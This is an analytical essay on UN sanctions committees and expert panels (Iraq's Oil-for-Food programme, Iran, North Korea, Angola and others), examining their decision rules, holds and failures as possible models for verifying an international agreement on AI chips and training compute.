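# UN Security Council sanctions committees and panels of experts as models for monitoring AI compliance

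## Sanctions committees, expert panels and the AI rules they might monitor

United Nations sanctions are restrictions that the Security Council orders every member state to apply to a country, an armed group, a firm or a person. The most common are arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans. The Council creates a committee of its own members to run each set of sanctions. For most sets, it also has the UN hire a few outside investigators, usually called a panel of experts, to find out who is breaking the rules. Since 1990 these bodies have vetted Iraq's imports, looked for the buyers of Iranian missile parts, traced weapons into Libya and followed North Korean ships.

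An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence would face some of the same problems as sanctions. The goods are small, valuable and easy to resell, buyers can conceal their identity by using other firms, and some of the states involved are powerful enough to obstruct an inquiry. These similarities raise the question of how much of the sanctions system would work for AI.

### Who decides and who investigates

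The Council's authority comes from the UN Charter. The UN reference page *Sanctions and other committees* traces sanctions to Article 41, which lets the Council enforce its decisions with measures short of armed force. Article 25 commits all member states to carry out those decisions, whether or not they had a vote. A resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). In May 2026, the renewal of sanctions on South Sudan received exactly the nine votes it needed, with China, Russia and all three African members among the six abstentions (United Nations, 2026).

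Article 29 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to set up the subsidiary bodies it needs, and is the legal basis for both sanctions committees and expert panels. A sanctions committee has the same 15 member states as the Council and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The committee keeps the list of sanctioned people and firms, rules on requests for exemptions, and is supposed to monitor whether states comply. One of the Council's elected members normally chairs it.

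A panel consists of individuals who serve in a personal capacity, usually on one-year contracts. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor 2024), a Harvard Law School guide, describes how they write to governments and companies, travel to the region, interview suspected violators and search public records. They then report to the committee or the Council. Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions and arms embargoes* lists a final report, a mid-term report and confidential monthly reports. The committee is then responsible for acting on the panel's recommendations.

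A panel can report that a named company shipped missile parts, but it cannot freeze the company's accounts or put it on the sanctions list. Part of the reason is legal. The Charter gives coercive power to the Council, which set up panels to assist its committees in a role that one of its working groups called "non-judiciary". Panels have no subpoena power, and they choose their own standards of evidence, which Kapoor places nearer to a balance of probabilities than to criminal proof. It would be odd to let a body with such loose procedures impose penalties. The political reason is probably stronger. States that vote for an investigation can still decide its consequences, including those for their allies. By some early accounts, committees typically did not accept panels' recommendations.

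States and courts can still use a panel's advice. A state that wants a firm added to the sanctions list can cite a panel's report as evidence, and panel findings have led to investigations in national courts. Kapoor cites a Dutch judgment of April 2017 in which the court noted that a December 2000 panel report on diamonds and arms in Sierra Leone had mentioned the defendant unfavourably.

Committees and panels also differ in how they end. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains that the Iran committee has no fixed term. A panel's term is generally a year, and renewing it is a substantive decision that any permanent member can veto. One permanent member can therefore end the investigation while the sanctions remain in force. This design is awkward for AI because the United States and China, the two leading developers, both hold a veto.

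### From Rhodesia to Angola

The Council created its first sanctions committee in 1968, for Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. The committee's job was to examine the Secretary-General's reports on the sanctions and to ask states about trade that might be evading them. It had no investigators. (The Council had asked for a small expert group on South Africa in 1963, but that group studied what policy to adopt, and who was breaking the rules did not come into it.)

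For some 25 years this was more or less the model, and it worked poorly because diplomats in New York had little way of knowing what was crossing a border in central Africa. In 1995 the Council set up a commission of inquiry to investigate reported breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda, and recommended that it have "five to ten impartial and internationally respected persons" as members. Hardly anyone had been enforcing the embargo. Kapoor's sources credit the commission with bringing it under close observation, but this doesn't show how many weapons the commission stopped.

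The lasting precedent came from Angola. In 1999 Robert Fowler, who chaired the Angola sanctions committee, saw that states were not enforcing the sanctions on UNITA, the rebel movement fighting the government. He proposed two panels, each with six months to trace UNITA's arms, oil, diamonds and money. The Council agreed, later merged the panels, and included some veterans of the Rwanda commission in the merged panel. Its March 2000 report named private companies and sitting heads of state as parties to the violations.

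The UN had not done anything quite like the Angola panel before. Kapoor cites a commentator who called it the "blueprint" for its successors. Panels on Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia soon followed, as did a monitoring body for Al-Qaida and the Taliban. All of them relied on the theory that public exposure can change behaviour. A president or diamond dealer who expects to appear in a UN document may behave better, and a government embarrassed by its own exporters may act against them. This works only if the target minds embarrassment and the Council is willing to let the panel keep publishing.

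### Four cases and the present count

The four regimes below supply most of the evidence on monitoring weapons-related trade.

| Case | Committee | Investigating body | Size | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 661 Committee (1990–2003), then 1518 Committee (from 2003) | No panel of experts; separate UN weapons inspectorates (1991–2007) | No panel | Inspectorates gone; the 1518 Committee remains, with a residual list |
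| Iran | 1737 Committee (2006–2016; back since September 2025, though Russia and China dispute this) | Panel of experts (2010–2016; new mandate 2025–2026) | Up to eight; nobody took up a post in 2025–2026 | Panel's mandate over after a double veto in September 2026 |
| Libya | 1970 Committee (from 2011) | Panel of experts (from 2011) | Up to eight at first, later six | Committee members discussed a panel report in the first half of 2026 |
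| North Korea | 1718 Committee (from 2006) | Panel of experts (2009–2024) | Seven, then eight from 2013 | Panel gone after a Russian veto; committee remains; 11 states report from outside the UN |

Each committee is numbered after the resolution that created it. Unlike the others, Iraq's first committee approved or blocked individual shipments and never had a panel of the Angola type. According to *Sanctions committees*, from Algeria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the committee that replaced it took over its list. Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) shows that this second committee still had a chair to replace at the end of 2025. The North Korea panel, which covered the whole world's trade with the country, had seven and then eight experts, according to the committee's annual report (UN Security Council, 2018).

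The Iran case shows several ways to stop a panel of experts. France, Germany and the United Kingdom restored the UN sanctions in September 2025, along with the sanctions committee and its panel, through snapback, a procedure that no veto could block. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General proposed members for the panel but never got them approved. The United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee* transcript records that a budget body advised against funding the experts in March 2026, citing slow progress in getting the panel running. On 17 September, when the panel had existed only on paper for a year, Russia and China vetoed an extension of its mandate. Eleven members voted for the extension, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The mandate had nine days left, based on the date in Anadolu's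 *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

The quarrel has also damaged committees unrelated to Iran, because Council members agree on all the committee chairs as one package. Russia and China will not accept a package that includes the Iran committee, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States long insisted on one that did. When Colombia proposed settling the Iran chair separately, the three Western members agreed, but Russia and China refused because the plan required the Iran committee to meet. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found no chairs in place for any of the Council's subsidiary bodies, the longest such gap since records of these appointments began in 1979. The country holding the Council's monthly presidency was doing little beyond urgent work, so committees were not hearing from their experts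 between reports. The deadlock had reached eight months by August, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

Kapoor counted nine expert bodies serving ten of the 14 sanctions committees in June 2024, with one team serving both the Al-Qaida and Taliban committees. *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions*, a 2025 article from the UN's political affairs department (DPPA), gives the same figures. An official count for late 2026 does not seem to be available. The Iran committee brings the total to 15 for the states that recognise it, while the total remains 14 for Russia and China. Its panel does not add to the number of expert bodies. If the other panels were all renewed in 2026, nine bodies still serve ten committees.

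At least two panels were renewed. The nine-vote resolution of May extended South Sudan's panel for a year. In November the Council unanimously renewed the Yemen panel and asked for it to grow from four members to six, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026) reports. But two months earlier the US deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, had complained that other states were delaying or refusing expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic. Clément (2025), in *United Nations expert panels*, calls the panels the Council's "eyes and ears" and judges them to be under considerable stress. That seems fair, but the stress is uneven. The two panels in the table that were lost outright covered nuclear and missile programmes, where the permanent members' own interests are most directly engaged.

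### Chips, training runs and two kinds of limit

AI chips are processors built for the calculations that train and run large AI models. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, and it can use thousands of chips for weeks or months. In AI, "compute" means computing power, and a compute threshold is a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a number, 10²⁵ operations, but only to trigger extra duties for the developer.

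The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why regulators might target compute even though people worry about the models. Outsiders cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings, whereas computing hardware is physical. The most capable systems need huge amounts of hardware, which sits in large buildings, can be counted and, unlike data or code, cannot be copied. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief also notes that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that pace, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be a sixteenth of the largest run in two years, so someone would have to keep revising it.

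An agreement could limit who holds chips, for example by banning sales to certain buyers or capping the number held outside declared sites. It could also, or instead, limit what anyone trains, regardless of who owns the hardware.

A rule that limits what a party may hold closely resembles an arms embargo. The evidence would be invoices, shipping papers, serial numbers and company registers, and sanctions panels have worked with such documents for 25 years. The rule would aim to constrain behaviour, which is where sanctions succeed most often, though still in a minority of cases. A United Nations fact sheet (2023) cites research that found UN targeted sanctions effective at constraining behaviour in 28% of cases and at forcing a change of behaviour in 10%.

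Breaches of a limit on training are harder to detect from outside. Suppose a chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁵ in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. The shipping papers would look identical if the same chips spent those twelve days answering customers' questions.

The Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, which would defeat checks based on tracing chip shipments. It describes a reporting scheme to address this, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the computing power confirms the notice before granting access. Cloud companies, which at least know their own customers, would then do much of the checking.

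### What exists for AI in December 2026

No international agreement limits how many AI chips a state may hold or how large a model anyone may train. Some governments restrict chip exports, and the European Union, the United States and China have each adopted audit or reporting measures for developers, but these are national or regional rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes two newer UN bodies. A scientific panel produces an annual report on AI's risks and opportunities, and a global dialogue brings governments, companies and civil society together once a year. Unlike the sanctions panels, the scientific panel assesses research rather than monitoring compliance, and military AI is outside its scope.

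The negotiations to create the UN's AI panel raised a familiar dispute over government influence on experts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating the experts and some role in guiding them, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel only reviews existing research, and states will fight harder over who serves on a body that investigates violations.

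Writers on verifying a future AI treaty have mostly looked to arms control. The case studies in the 2024 paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements* include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and expects an AI treaty to need some hybrid of existing inspection regimes. It envisages verification on a scale well beyond that of any sanctions panel. The IAEA, for example, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

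Proposals to monitor AI with a sanctions-style panel are hard to find and may not exist. The closest work is a study by UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, which examines sanctions panels alongside the compliance systems of world health and trade law, but it concerns weapons of mass destruction. The neglect is understandable, since inspectors with rights of entry can learn far more than consultants without them. But inspectors get those rights from states that have agreed to admit them. Sanctions panels were designed to investigate states that have agreed to nothing, when the useful evidence is held by suppliers, shippers and banks abroad. Monitors would face the same situation if chips left a treaty's members for a country outside it.

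## How sanctions committees decide: consensus, objections and holds

A panel's findings lead to UN penalties only if governments agree to act on them, and any one of the 15 governments in a sanctions committee can block action. On 5 December 2025 the United States asked the North Korea committee to add seven ships to its sanctions list for breaking UN sanctions. China and Russia apparently put a hold on the request until mid-June, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

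### From proposal to decision

Committees can settle most business of this kind without a meeting. A state sends the chair its proposal and supporting case, and the chair circulates both with a deadline, typically five or ten working days away. If no member objects in time, the proposal passes, so a small delegation with no view on it doesn't have to take a position. A request for an exemption, such as one from an aid agency that wants to send machinery into a country under sanctions, follows much the same procedure.

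A member can block a proposal by objecting, unless it later withdraws the objection. It can also place a hold, which is formally only a request for more time. Guidelines commonly limit a hold to about six months, with some room for extension, so China and Russia seem to have used roughly all the time allowed in the case of the ships. Some guidelines call for reasons, but nobody is responsible for judging whether they are adequate, so a member can keep saying it needs more information even after receiving what it requested.

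If the members still cannot agree, the committee can refer the matter to the Council. The other members can outvote an elected member there, but a permanent member can veto what it blocked in the committee.

Holds can affect more than ships. In the 1990s they delayed large numbers of Iraqi import contracts, and they can also keep a panel from starting work. In December 2025 a committee chair told the Council that a hold on the nomination of its experts had disrupted the committee's work that year, according to the United Nations' *10069th Meeting (PM)*.

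### The arithmetic of unanimity

The Council can make procedural decisions more easily than its sanctions committees can. Under Article 27 of the Charter, these decisions need nine votes and no member can veto them. When the Council met in September 2026 to vote on the Iran panel, Russia objected to the meeting's agenda item, Anadolu reports. In a committee, that objection would have been enough to block the item, but the Council went ahead with the meeting, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes until the substantive vote.

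A hypothetical example shows how much the decision rule matters. If each of the 15 members independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, consensus would succeed about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). A substantive vote in the Council would succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), because it requires that none of the five permanent members object, and the nine votes it also needs would then be almost certain. A procedural vote would fail only if seven or more members objected, which would happen three or four times in a million.

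In practice, members' objections are correlated. China and Russia together placed holds on the seven ships and would probably do the same with the next seven, while most other members would object to neither group. The 46% is therefore too low for routine business, which nobody has a reason to oppose. It is far too high for a proposal that affects an ally of a permanent member, where the chance of approval may be close to zero however good the evidence. A committee could approve nearly everything that came before it and still fail at the most important part of its job, so a high approval rate would not be enough to show that a future AI committee was working well.

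### Counting barrels and counting operations

The North Korea committee has also struggled to agree on how much refined petroleum the country has imported. In December 2017 the Council limited these imports to 500,000 barrels a year and required sellers to report their deliveries to the committee. In July 2018 the United States told the committee that smuggled cargoes had already taken the total past the cap, and asked it to halt further sales for the year. Russia and China put the request on hold and asked for more detail. They did much the same with a similar request in June 2019.

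The American figure depended on counts of tanker visits and on assumptions about how full the tankers were, so there was some reason to ask for detail. But Russia and China were also the states reporting fuel sales to North Korea, and under a halt they would have had to stop those sales.

The members also disagreed over how to convert tonnes into barrels. The cap is in barrels, which measure volume, but Russia and China reported their sales in tonnes, which measure weight. The conversion depends on the fuel, since a tonne of diesel fills roughly 7.5 barrels and a tonne of petrol roughly 8.5. Reported sales of 62,500 tonnes in a year would be about 469,000 barrels if they were all diesel, which is under the cap, but about 531,000 if they were all petrol, which is over it. The Council had not specified a conversion factor when it set the cap, so the decision fell to a committee in which the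 sellers could block any answer they disliked.

A limit on training compute would have a worse version of the same problem. Monitors might know how many chips a developer used and for how long, but chips rarely run at their maximum speed, so monitors would also have to estimate utilisation, the share of that maximum the run achieved. For example, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 15 days at full speed. At 40% utilisation the total would be just over 10²⁵, and at 30% it would be about 7.8 × 10²⁴. If the limit were 10²⁵, whether the developer had complied would depend on the utilisation estimate.

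Besides utilisation, the parties would have to agree on which computation to count. Chips can do arithmetic at several levels of precision, so the parties would need to decide whether a low-precision operation counts the same as a high-precision one. They would also need to decide how to treat abandoned runs, further training of a finished model, and computation an older model uses to produce training data for a new one. A developer close to the limit would favour whichever counting rule kept it under, and its government would probably support that rule.

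The obvious remedy is to write the counting method into the agreement before anyone knows whom it will favour, and to keep it in force until the parties adopt another. This would have prevented the North Korea committee's argument about tonnes. It would only partly solve the problem for AI, because chips and training methods change quickly and the counting method would need revising. If each revision required consensus, the parties could be left with an obsolete formula.

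### A year without chairs

Committees need a chair to keep casework moving. Chairs manage requests to add names to the sanctions lists or remove them, as Security Council Report's *May 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) explains, and they follow up when a case stalls. By practice, the Council announces its chairs in a presidential note, which requires consensus, according to Sievers and Daws (2025) in *Five months after target date, Council finally names 2025 bureaux*. Any of the 15 members can therefore in effect veto a chair's appointment, although the Charter does not require them all to approve it.

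For some years this did little harm. The note was three working days late in 2021, seven in 2022 and 17 in 2023, and it was on time in 2024. The next one, the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025), came out on 29 May 2025 and named chairs whose terms ended that December. Sievers and Daws called the delay an anomaly that was unlikely to recur, but the following year's delay was longer.

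The 2026 dispute began before Iran became an issue. The elected members had sent their proposed list of chairs to the permanent members by October 2025 but got no answer until late December. The United States apparently objected to Colombia chairing the Haiti committee because the two countries' presidents were quarrelling, and Colombia gave up its bid. A harder disagreement over the Iran committee then held up the whole package of chairs. Sievers and Daws counted 24 Council subsidiary bodies in 2025.

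Each month's Council president has been standing in for the missing chairs. Security Council Report found that presidents generally processed exemption requests and new listing proposals, and that seven committees held informal discussions of their panels' reports between March and the end of June. But a president's national position can affect how it does the job. China, which held the presidency in May, preferred not to circulate the Iran committee's report for members' approval, so Colombia circulated it when it became president in June. Some members also seem to have wanted the arrangement to work badly, because they thought well-functioning committees would reduce the pressure on the negotiators.

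That pressure has achieved little. On 19 August the ten elected members and the five due to join in January jointly and publicly said that the stand-in arrangement "must not become the new normal" and called on those withholding agreement to compromise (Latvian Foreign Ministry, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members (E-10)*, 2026). Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told The National that Russia was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions, with China's implicit support. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider sanctions that he said were no longer justified, naming those on North Korea, Sudan, South Sudan and the Central African Republic.

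The deadlock probably lasted at least into November. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* collects short notices of the Council's quarterly discussions of the North Korea committee. In the notices from August 2024 to August 2026, the chair is listed as the person briefing the Council whenever the committee had one. When it had none, the opening lines mention only that members would discuss the report. The November 2026 notice uses the wording from the months without a chair. This evidence is indirect, and the deadlock could have been settled in the following weeks, but no report of a settlement has surfaced.

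An AI agreement could easily avoid much of this. Sievers and Daws suggest letting any chair whose country is still on the Council stay in post until the members agree on a successor, which would have kept 13 of the 24 bodies fully working in early 2025. Appointing chairs one at a time would also stop a dispute over one body from spreading to the rest. Neither change would get Russia and China to accept an Iran committee, but both would limit the damage to the other bodies' work.

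### When the monitored state has a vote

Russia, reportedly one of North Korea's arms customers, sits on the committee that oversees sanctions on North Korea. North Korea itself has no seat. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites a South Korean state-funded institute's estimate that North Korea had sent 21,000 personnel to Russia by December 2025. It also cites the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, which found that sanctioned Russian ships had carried between 8 million and 11 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea to Russia since mid-2023. UN sanctions forbid North Korea to export arms and other states to buy them. If these findings are right, Russia is taking part in violations that it helps to judge as one of the committee's 15 members.

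The Charter's conflict-of-interest rule requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. The rule doesn't cover sanctions, which come under a different chapter, so Russia could veto the renewal of the North Korea panel's mandate in 2024 and can still place holds on proposals in the committee.

Russia and China defend their position by accusing the United States of heightening tension and offering North Korea too little reason to negotiate, and they have argued for easing sanctions because of the harm to civilians, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A government could hold those views sincerely, but the committee cannot distinguish a principled objection from a self-interested one, and under its rules both have the same effect.

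Under an AI agreement the conflict of interest would be more direct. The United States and China would be the main subjects of monitoring, and a committee modelled on the UN's would ask each of them to approve findings about its own data centres and developers. Each would also face pressure to protect suppliers and cloud companies in friendly countries. The committee might consider cases against smaller members fairly, unless they had a patron, but the most important cases would stall.

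Moving the finding of fact to a body that can vote helps somewhat. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaching its nuclear obligations. A day later, Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the Iran sanctions committee (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The board's finding stood, and other governments could act on it on their own, but it did not get the committee reactivated.

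### What consensus protects

The Iran sanctions show the risk of letting an AI agreement decide simply by majority. Snapback bypassed the veto, and Russia and China responded by refusing to recognise the Iran committee and blocking the chairs of all the other sanctions committees. The majority got its decision on paper but lost the cooperation of two states that the sanctions depended on. If an AI body outvoted the United States or China, the loser could respond in the same way or leave altogether, and an agreement on advanced AI without one of them would be worth little.

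Consensus also protects the accused. A listing can freeze a firm's assets worldwide without a trial, but any single member can block one that rests on thin evidence or a rival's commercial interest. If an AI agreement let a bare majority decide, that majority might be tempted to cut a competitor off from chips because of a disputed estimate of utilisation, and states with large AI industries would consider that risk before signing.

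A middle course is to keep consensus but change what happens when it fails. The Council did this in 2011 for people on the Al-Qaida list. An independent ombudsperson reviews their requests for removal. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the committee agrees by consensus to keep it or a member takes the matter to the Council. One member can no longer keep a name on the list merely by objecting in the committee. An AI agreement could likewise let a technical body's count of a training run stand unless all the parties rejected it. The United States and China would have to accept that rule in advance, even though the first disputed count might well be of a run in one of their own data centres.

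## Checking goods before shipment: Iraq's 661 Committee and the Oil-for-Food Programme

From 1997 to 2003, the 661 Committee, which ran the sanctions on Iraq, and a UN office examined contracts for Iraq's civilian imports before the goods could enter the country. Sanctions committees usually hear about a suspicious shipment after it has arrived, if at all. The 661 Committee's advance checks make it one of the nearest precedents for an international body that would license sales of AI chips. Its members held up billions of dollars' worth of goods that might have had a military use, while Iraq's government took an illegal cut of thousands of approved contracts.

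### An embargo with an exception

The Security Council adopted resolution 661 on 6 August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The resolution banned nearly all trade with Iraq and created the 661 Committee. At first the committee had fairly little to do beyond ruling on donations of food and other essentials. The fullest account of what followed is *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), by the Independent Inquiry Committee, chaired by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve.

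In 1991 Iraq turned down two offers to let it sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Its leaders feared that relief would take away the pressure to lift the sanctions altogether. The Security Council made a more attractive offer in Resolution 986 of April 1995, and Iraq accepted it in May 1996. By then the general in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes had defected and exposed so much about them that an early end to sanctions was no longer likely.

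Under resolution 986, Iraq could sell oil but could not access the money. Buyers paid into an escrow account (one that a third party controls until agreed conditions are met) at the French bank BNP. The UN set aside 53% of the proceeds (59% from 2000) for goods for central and southern Iraq and 13% for the Kurdish north, where UN agencies did most of the buying. Most of the rest went to compensating victims of the Gulf War. At first, Iraq could sell up to $2 billion of oil every six months, but the Council raised the limit in 1998 and removed it in December 1999. Total sales reached $64.2 billion.

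Iraq kept the right to choose its oil customers and, outside the north, its suppliers. The UN had reasoned that Iraq could market its own oil most efficiently and that it would be very odd for the UN to trade oil. This was commercially reasonable, but the right to choose gave Iraq something to bargain with.

### The path of a contract

If an Iraqi ministry wanted water pumps, they first had to appear in a distribution plan, which Iraq proposed for each six-month phase and the Secretary-General approved. The ministry then chose a supplier and signed a contract. The supplier's government submitted the contract through its mission in New York to the Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP), the UN department that ran the scheme from late 1997. Some governments did their own checks first. Sweden required an export licence from its trade board.

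For a shipment of pumps, for example, customs experts at the UN's Office of the Iraq Programme checked the price, whether the pumps were on the list of approved supplies and whether the programme's account had money for them. They sent a report to the 661 Committee, whose members had two days to object to food and medicine and seven days to object to other goods. If nobody objected, the supplier could ship. The bank could pay only after private inspectors working for the UN, first from Lloyd's Register and later from the Swiss firm Cotecna, had certified the pumps at one of four entry points.

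Paying on arrival was a good safeguard because a supplier that sold the pumps to someone else on the way would lose the programme's payment. But an inspector at the border could not tell whether the price was genuine or who would be using the pumps a year later. Iraq's government distributed the goods in the centre and south itself, with UN staff observing. According to Iraqi officials interviewed by the inquiry, civilian ministries often bought goods on behalf of the Defence Ministry and the intelligence services, which could not legitimately take part in the programme. Vehicles, especially trucks, were the most common goods obtained this way, and the Ministry of Agriculture was one of the larger buyers. A committee could review a truck's specifications for months without learning that the military would use it.

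### Holds and the Goods Review List

John Ruggie, a former UN official, put the number of contracts at about 36,000 in evidence to Congress that the inquiry quotes. That is roughly 16 a day for six years, and few members had the staff to read them. The United States sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies examined it. Britain had a similar system. Officials told the inquiry that the United States placed about 90% of the holds and Britain about 10%. Several other members never placed one.

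Officials disagreed at the time about American and British motives. American officials acknowledged that they took a broader view of dual-use goods than other members did, and a Dutch official suspected that some holds had more to do with bringing down the Iraqi government. A Portuguese official thought the Americans and British objected most because only they had the staff to check the goods.

By early 2002 the head of OIP, Benon Sevan, had written to the committee's chair expressing "grave concern" at the surge in holds. A UN news item, which CASI, a British group campaigning against the sanctions, circulated on its mailing list, reported both the letter and a total of 1,265 contracts on hold, worth $4.28 billion. Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) gave a record total of $5.3 billion that February, with $4.6 billion for humanitarian supplies and $703 million for oil equipment. The United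 States had placed nearly all the holds. For comparison, Iraq spent $34.5 billion on goods for the centre and south over the life of the programme.

As a first remedy, in December 1999 the Council created a "green list" of items with no foreseeable military use, such as food and medicine, which OIP could approve by itself. Everything else still went to the committee. In May 2002 the Council adopted the Goods Review List in resolution 1409, and from then on only items on that list went to the committee. UN weapons inspectors and the IAEA helped OIP decide whether an application contained a listed item. If it did not, the contract counted as approved, and committee members could no longer block it.

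The new list ran to 300 pages, according to a US government text, *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*. Listed goods included certain advanced telecommunications equipment, as the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme for Six Months* (2001) noted when the Council approved a first version. Even so, OIP cleared a good deal of the backlog by putting many of the held contracts through the new procedure. One of the contracts it released was for fogging machines, which the United States and Britain had put on hold, presumably because machines that spray insecticide could also spray chemical or biological agents. The machines were not on the list, so OIP approved them in November 2002.

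States still disagreed about weapons risk, but they could now argue once about a category of goods instead of arguing about every contract. They also had to keep the categories up to date. The Council changed the biological, chemical and missile entries after only seven months, with Russia and Syria abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002).

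### Surcharges, kickbacks and smuggling

OIP's experts had also flagged the price of the fogging-machine contract as too high, and high prices were often a sign that a supplier was paying kickbacks to Iraq.

Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up the Volcker inquiry in April 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, and the Council endorsed it. Its staff of more than 75 people from 28 countries held over 1,100 interviews, collected more than 12 million pages of documents, copied the computers of scores of UN employees and obtained records from about 30 financial institutions. No panel of five or eight experts has had comparable resources. Investigators could also read the Iraqi ministries' careful records of the illegal payments, because the government that kept them had fallen. The inquiry's findings are therefore weak evidence of what anyone could have proved in 2001.

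Iraq collected secret surcharges from buyers of its oil. The UN had to approve a fair market price each month, and Iraq pressed for a low one so that buyers could pay the surcharge and still profit. Suppose the approved price was $20 a barrel when the oil was worth $20.40. A buyer could pay $20 into the escrow account and 30 cents secretly to Iraq, and still gain 10 cents a barrel. Iraq first asked for 10 cents a barrel in August 2000, then demanded 50 and settled for 25 to 30. Some buyers paid into accounts in Jordan and Lebanon. Others took cash to Iraqi embassies, and Russian companies delivered more than $52 million to the one in Moscow. The surcharges raised a total of $229 million.

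The United States and Britain eventually ended Iraq's oil surcharge by placing holds on oil prices. From autumn 2001 they delayed approving each month's price until the month was over, then accepted it only if it matched what the market had paid. This left buyers with little margin from which to pay a surcharge. Iraq's exports fell, which also reduced the money for food, and Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002.

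Iraq made much more from the goods it bought, by overpaying suppliers, who returned the excess. By the end of 2000 a supplier generally had to agree to return at least 10% of the contract's value. For goods worth $1 million, the parties would write a contract for $1.1 million. The escrow account paid the full amount, and the supplier passed $100,000 to an account that Iraq controlled. The parties might describe the extra as "after-sales service" in the paperwork. In 1999 Iraq had also begun charging suppliers separately for transport inside the country, a cost the government should have borne itself.

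The Independent Inquiry Committee's final report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Iraq under the programme, and surcharges to the contracts of 139 of the 248 oil buyers. In some cases, an agent may have paid the kickback without the company's knowledge. Kickbacks and transport fees brought the regime $1.55 billion, and surcharges raised the total to about $1.8 billion.

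Iraq also sold oil outside the programme, mostly to or through its neighbours. *Observations on the Oil for Food Program* (Christoff, 2004), testimony for Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that Iraq earned $5.7 billion from smuggled oil between 1997 and 2002. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a CIA investigation's figure of $10.9 billion. On either estimate, smuggling earned at least three times the $1.8 billion that the inquiry found in surcharges and kickbacks.

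These sales were not much of a secret. The 661 Committee formally "took note" of Jordan's oil imports early on and took no further action. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007) records that investigators questioned why committee members, including the United States, had done nothing in ten years to stop such sales. Some of the buyers were friendly with the governments enforcing the sanctions and had lost much trade because of the embargo. The GAO faulted the UN for not addressing those losses.

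### Why the prices got through

In 2001 and 2002, OIP reported concerns about price to the committee on at least 70 contracts. In one report it noted that school desks cost about 50% more than in earlier applications, and in another that computers were priced at about twice their market value. Members appear to have put only one of the 70 contracts on hold because of its price. The account paid out on 46 of them. The Independent Inquiry Committee later found evidence that Iraq had demanded kickbacks on at least 45 of the 70, but could confirm that Iraq collected them on only nine.

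When OIP asked suppliers to explain their prices, it passed the answers on without assessing them. One supplier's reasons included "[b]etter negotiation with the client". OIP did not think it had the authority to reject a contract for being too expensive, but some committee members told the inquiry that they had left prices to OIP. The GAO's auditors found it unclear how OIP had carried out its price checks and what the committee had done about kickbacks.

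Britain sent OIP a list of 15 suspicious contracts in April 2001. Several included fees for after-sales service, and in one case the supplier had more or less called its charge a surcharge. Fourteen of the 15 went ahead. The official responsible did not take the list to the full committee because it would have been "yet another agenda item in limbo".

That was probably a fair prediction. A month earlier the United States had proposed some mild measures, such as asking governments to tell their companies that kickbacks were illegal and printing the same warning on approval letters. France and Russia said they were waiting for instructions from their capitals, and the committee never adopted the proposals. Russia said there was nothing to investigate because there were only rumours, though without an investigation the committee had little chance of finding better evidence. OIP did not help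 when it told the committee in February 2001 that it had received no formal complaints from governments. It had received complaints about kickbacks, some in writing.

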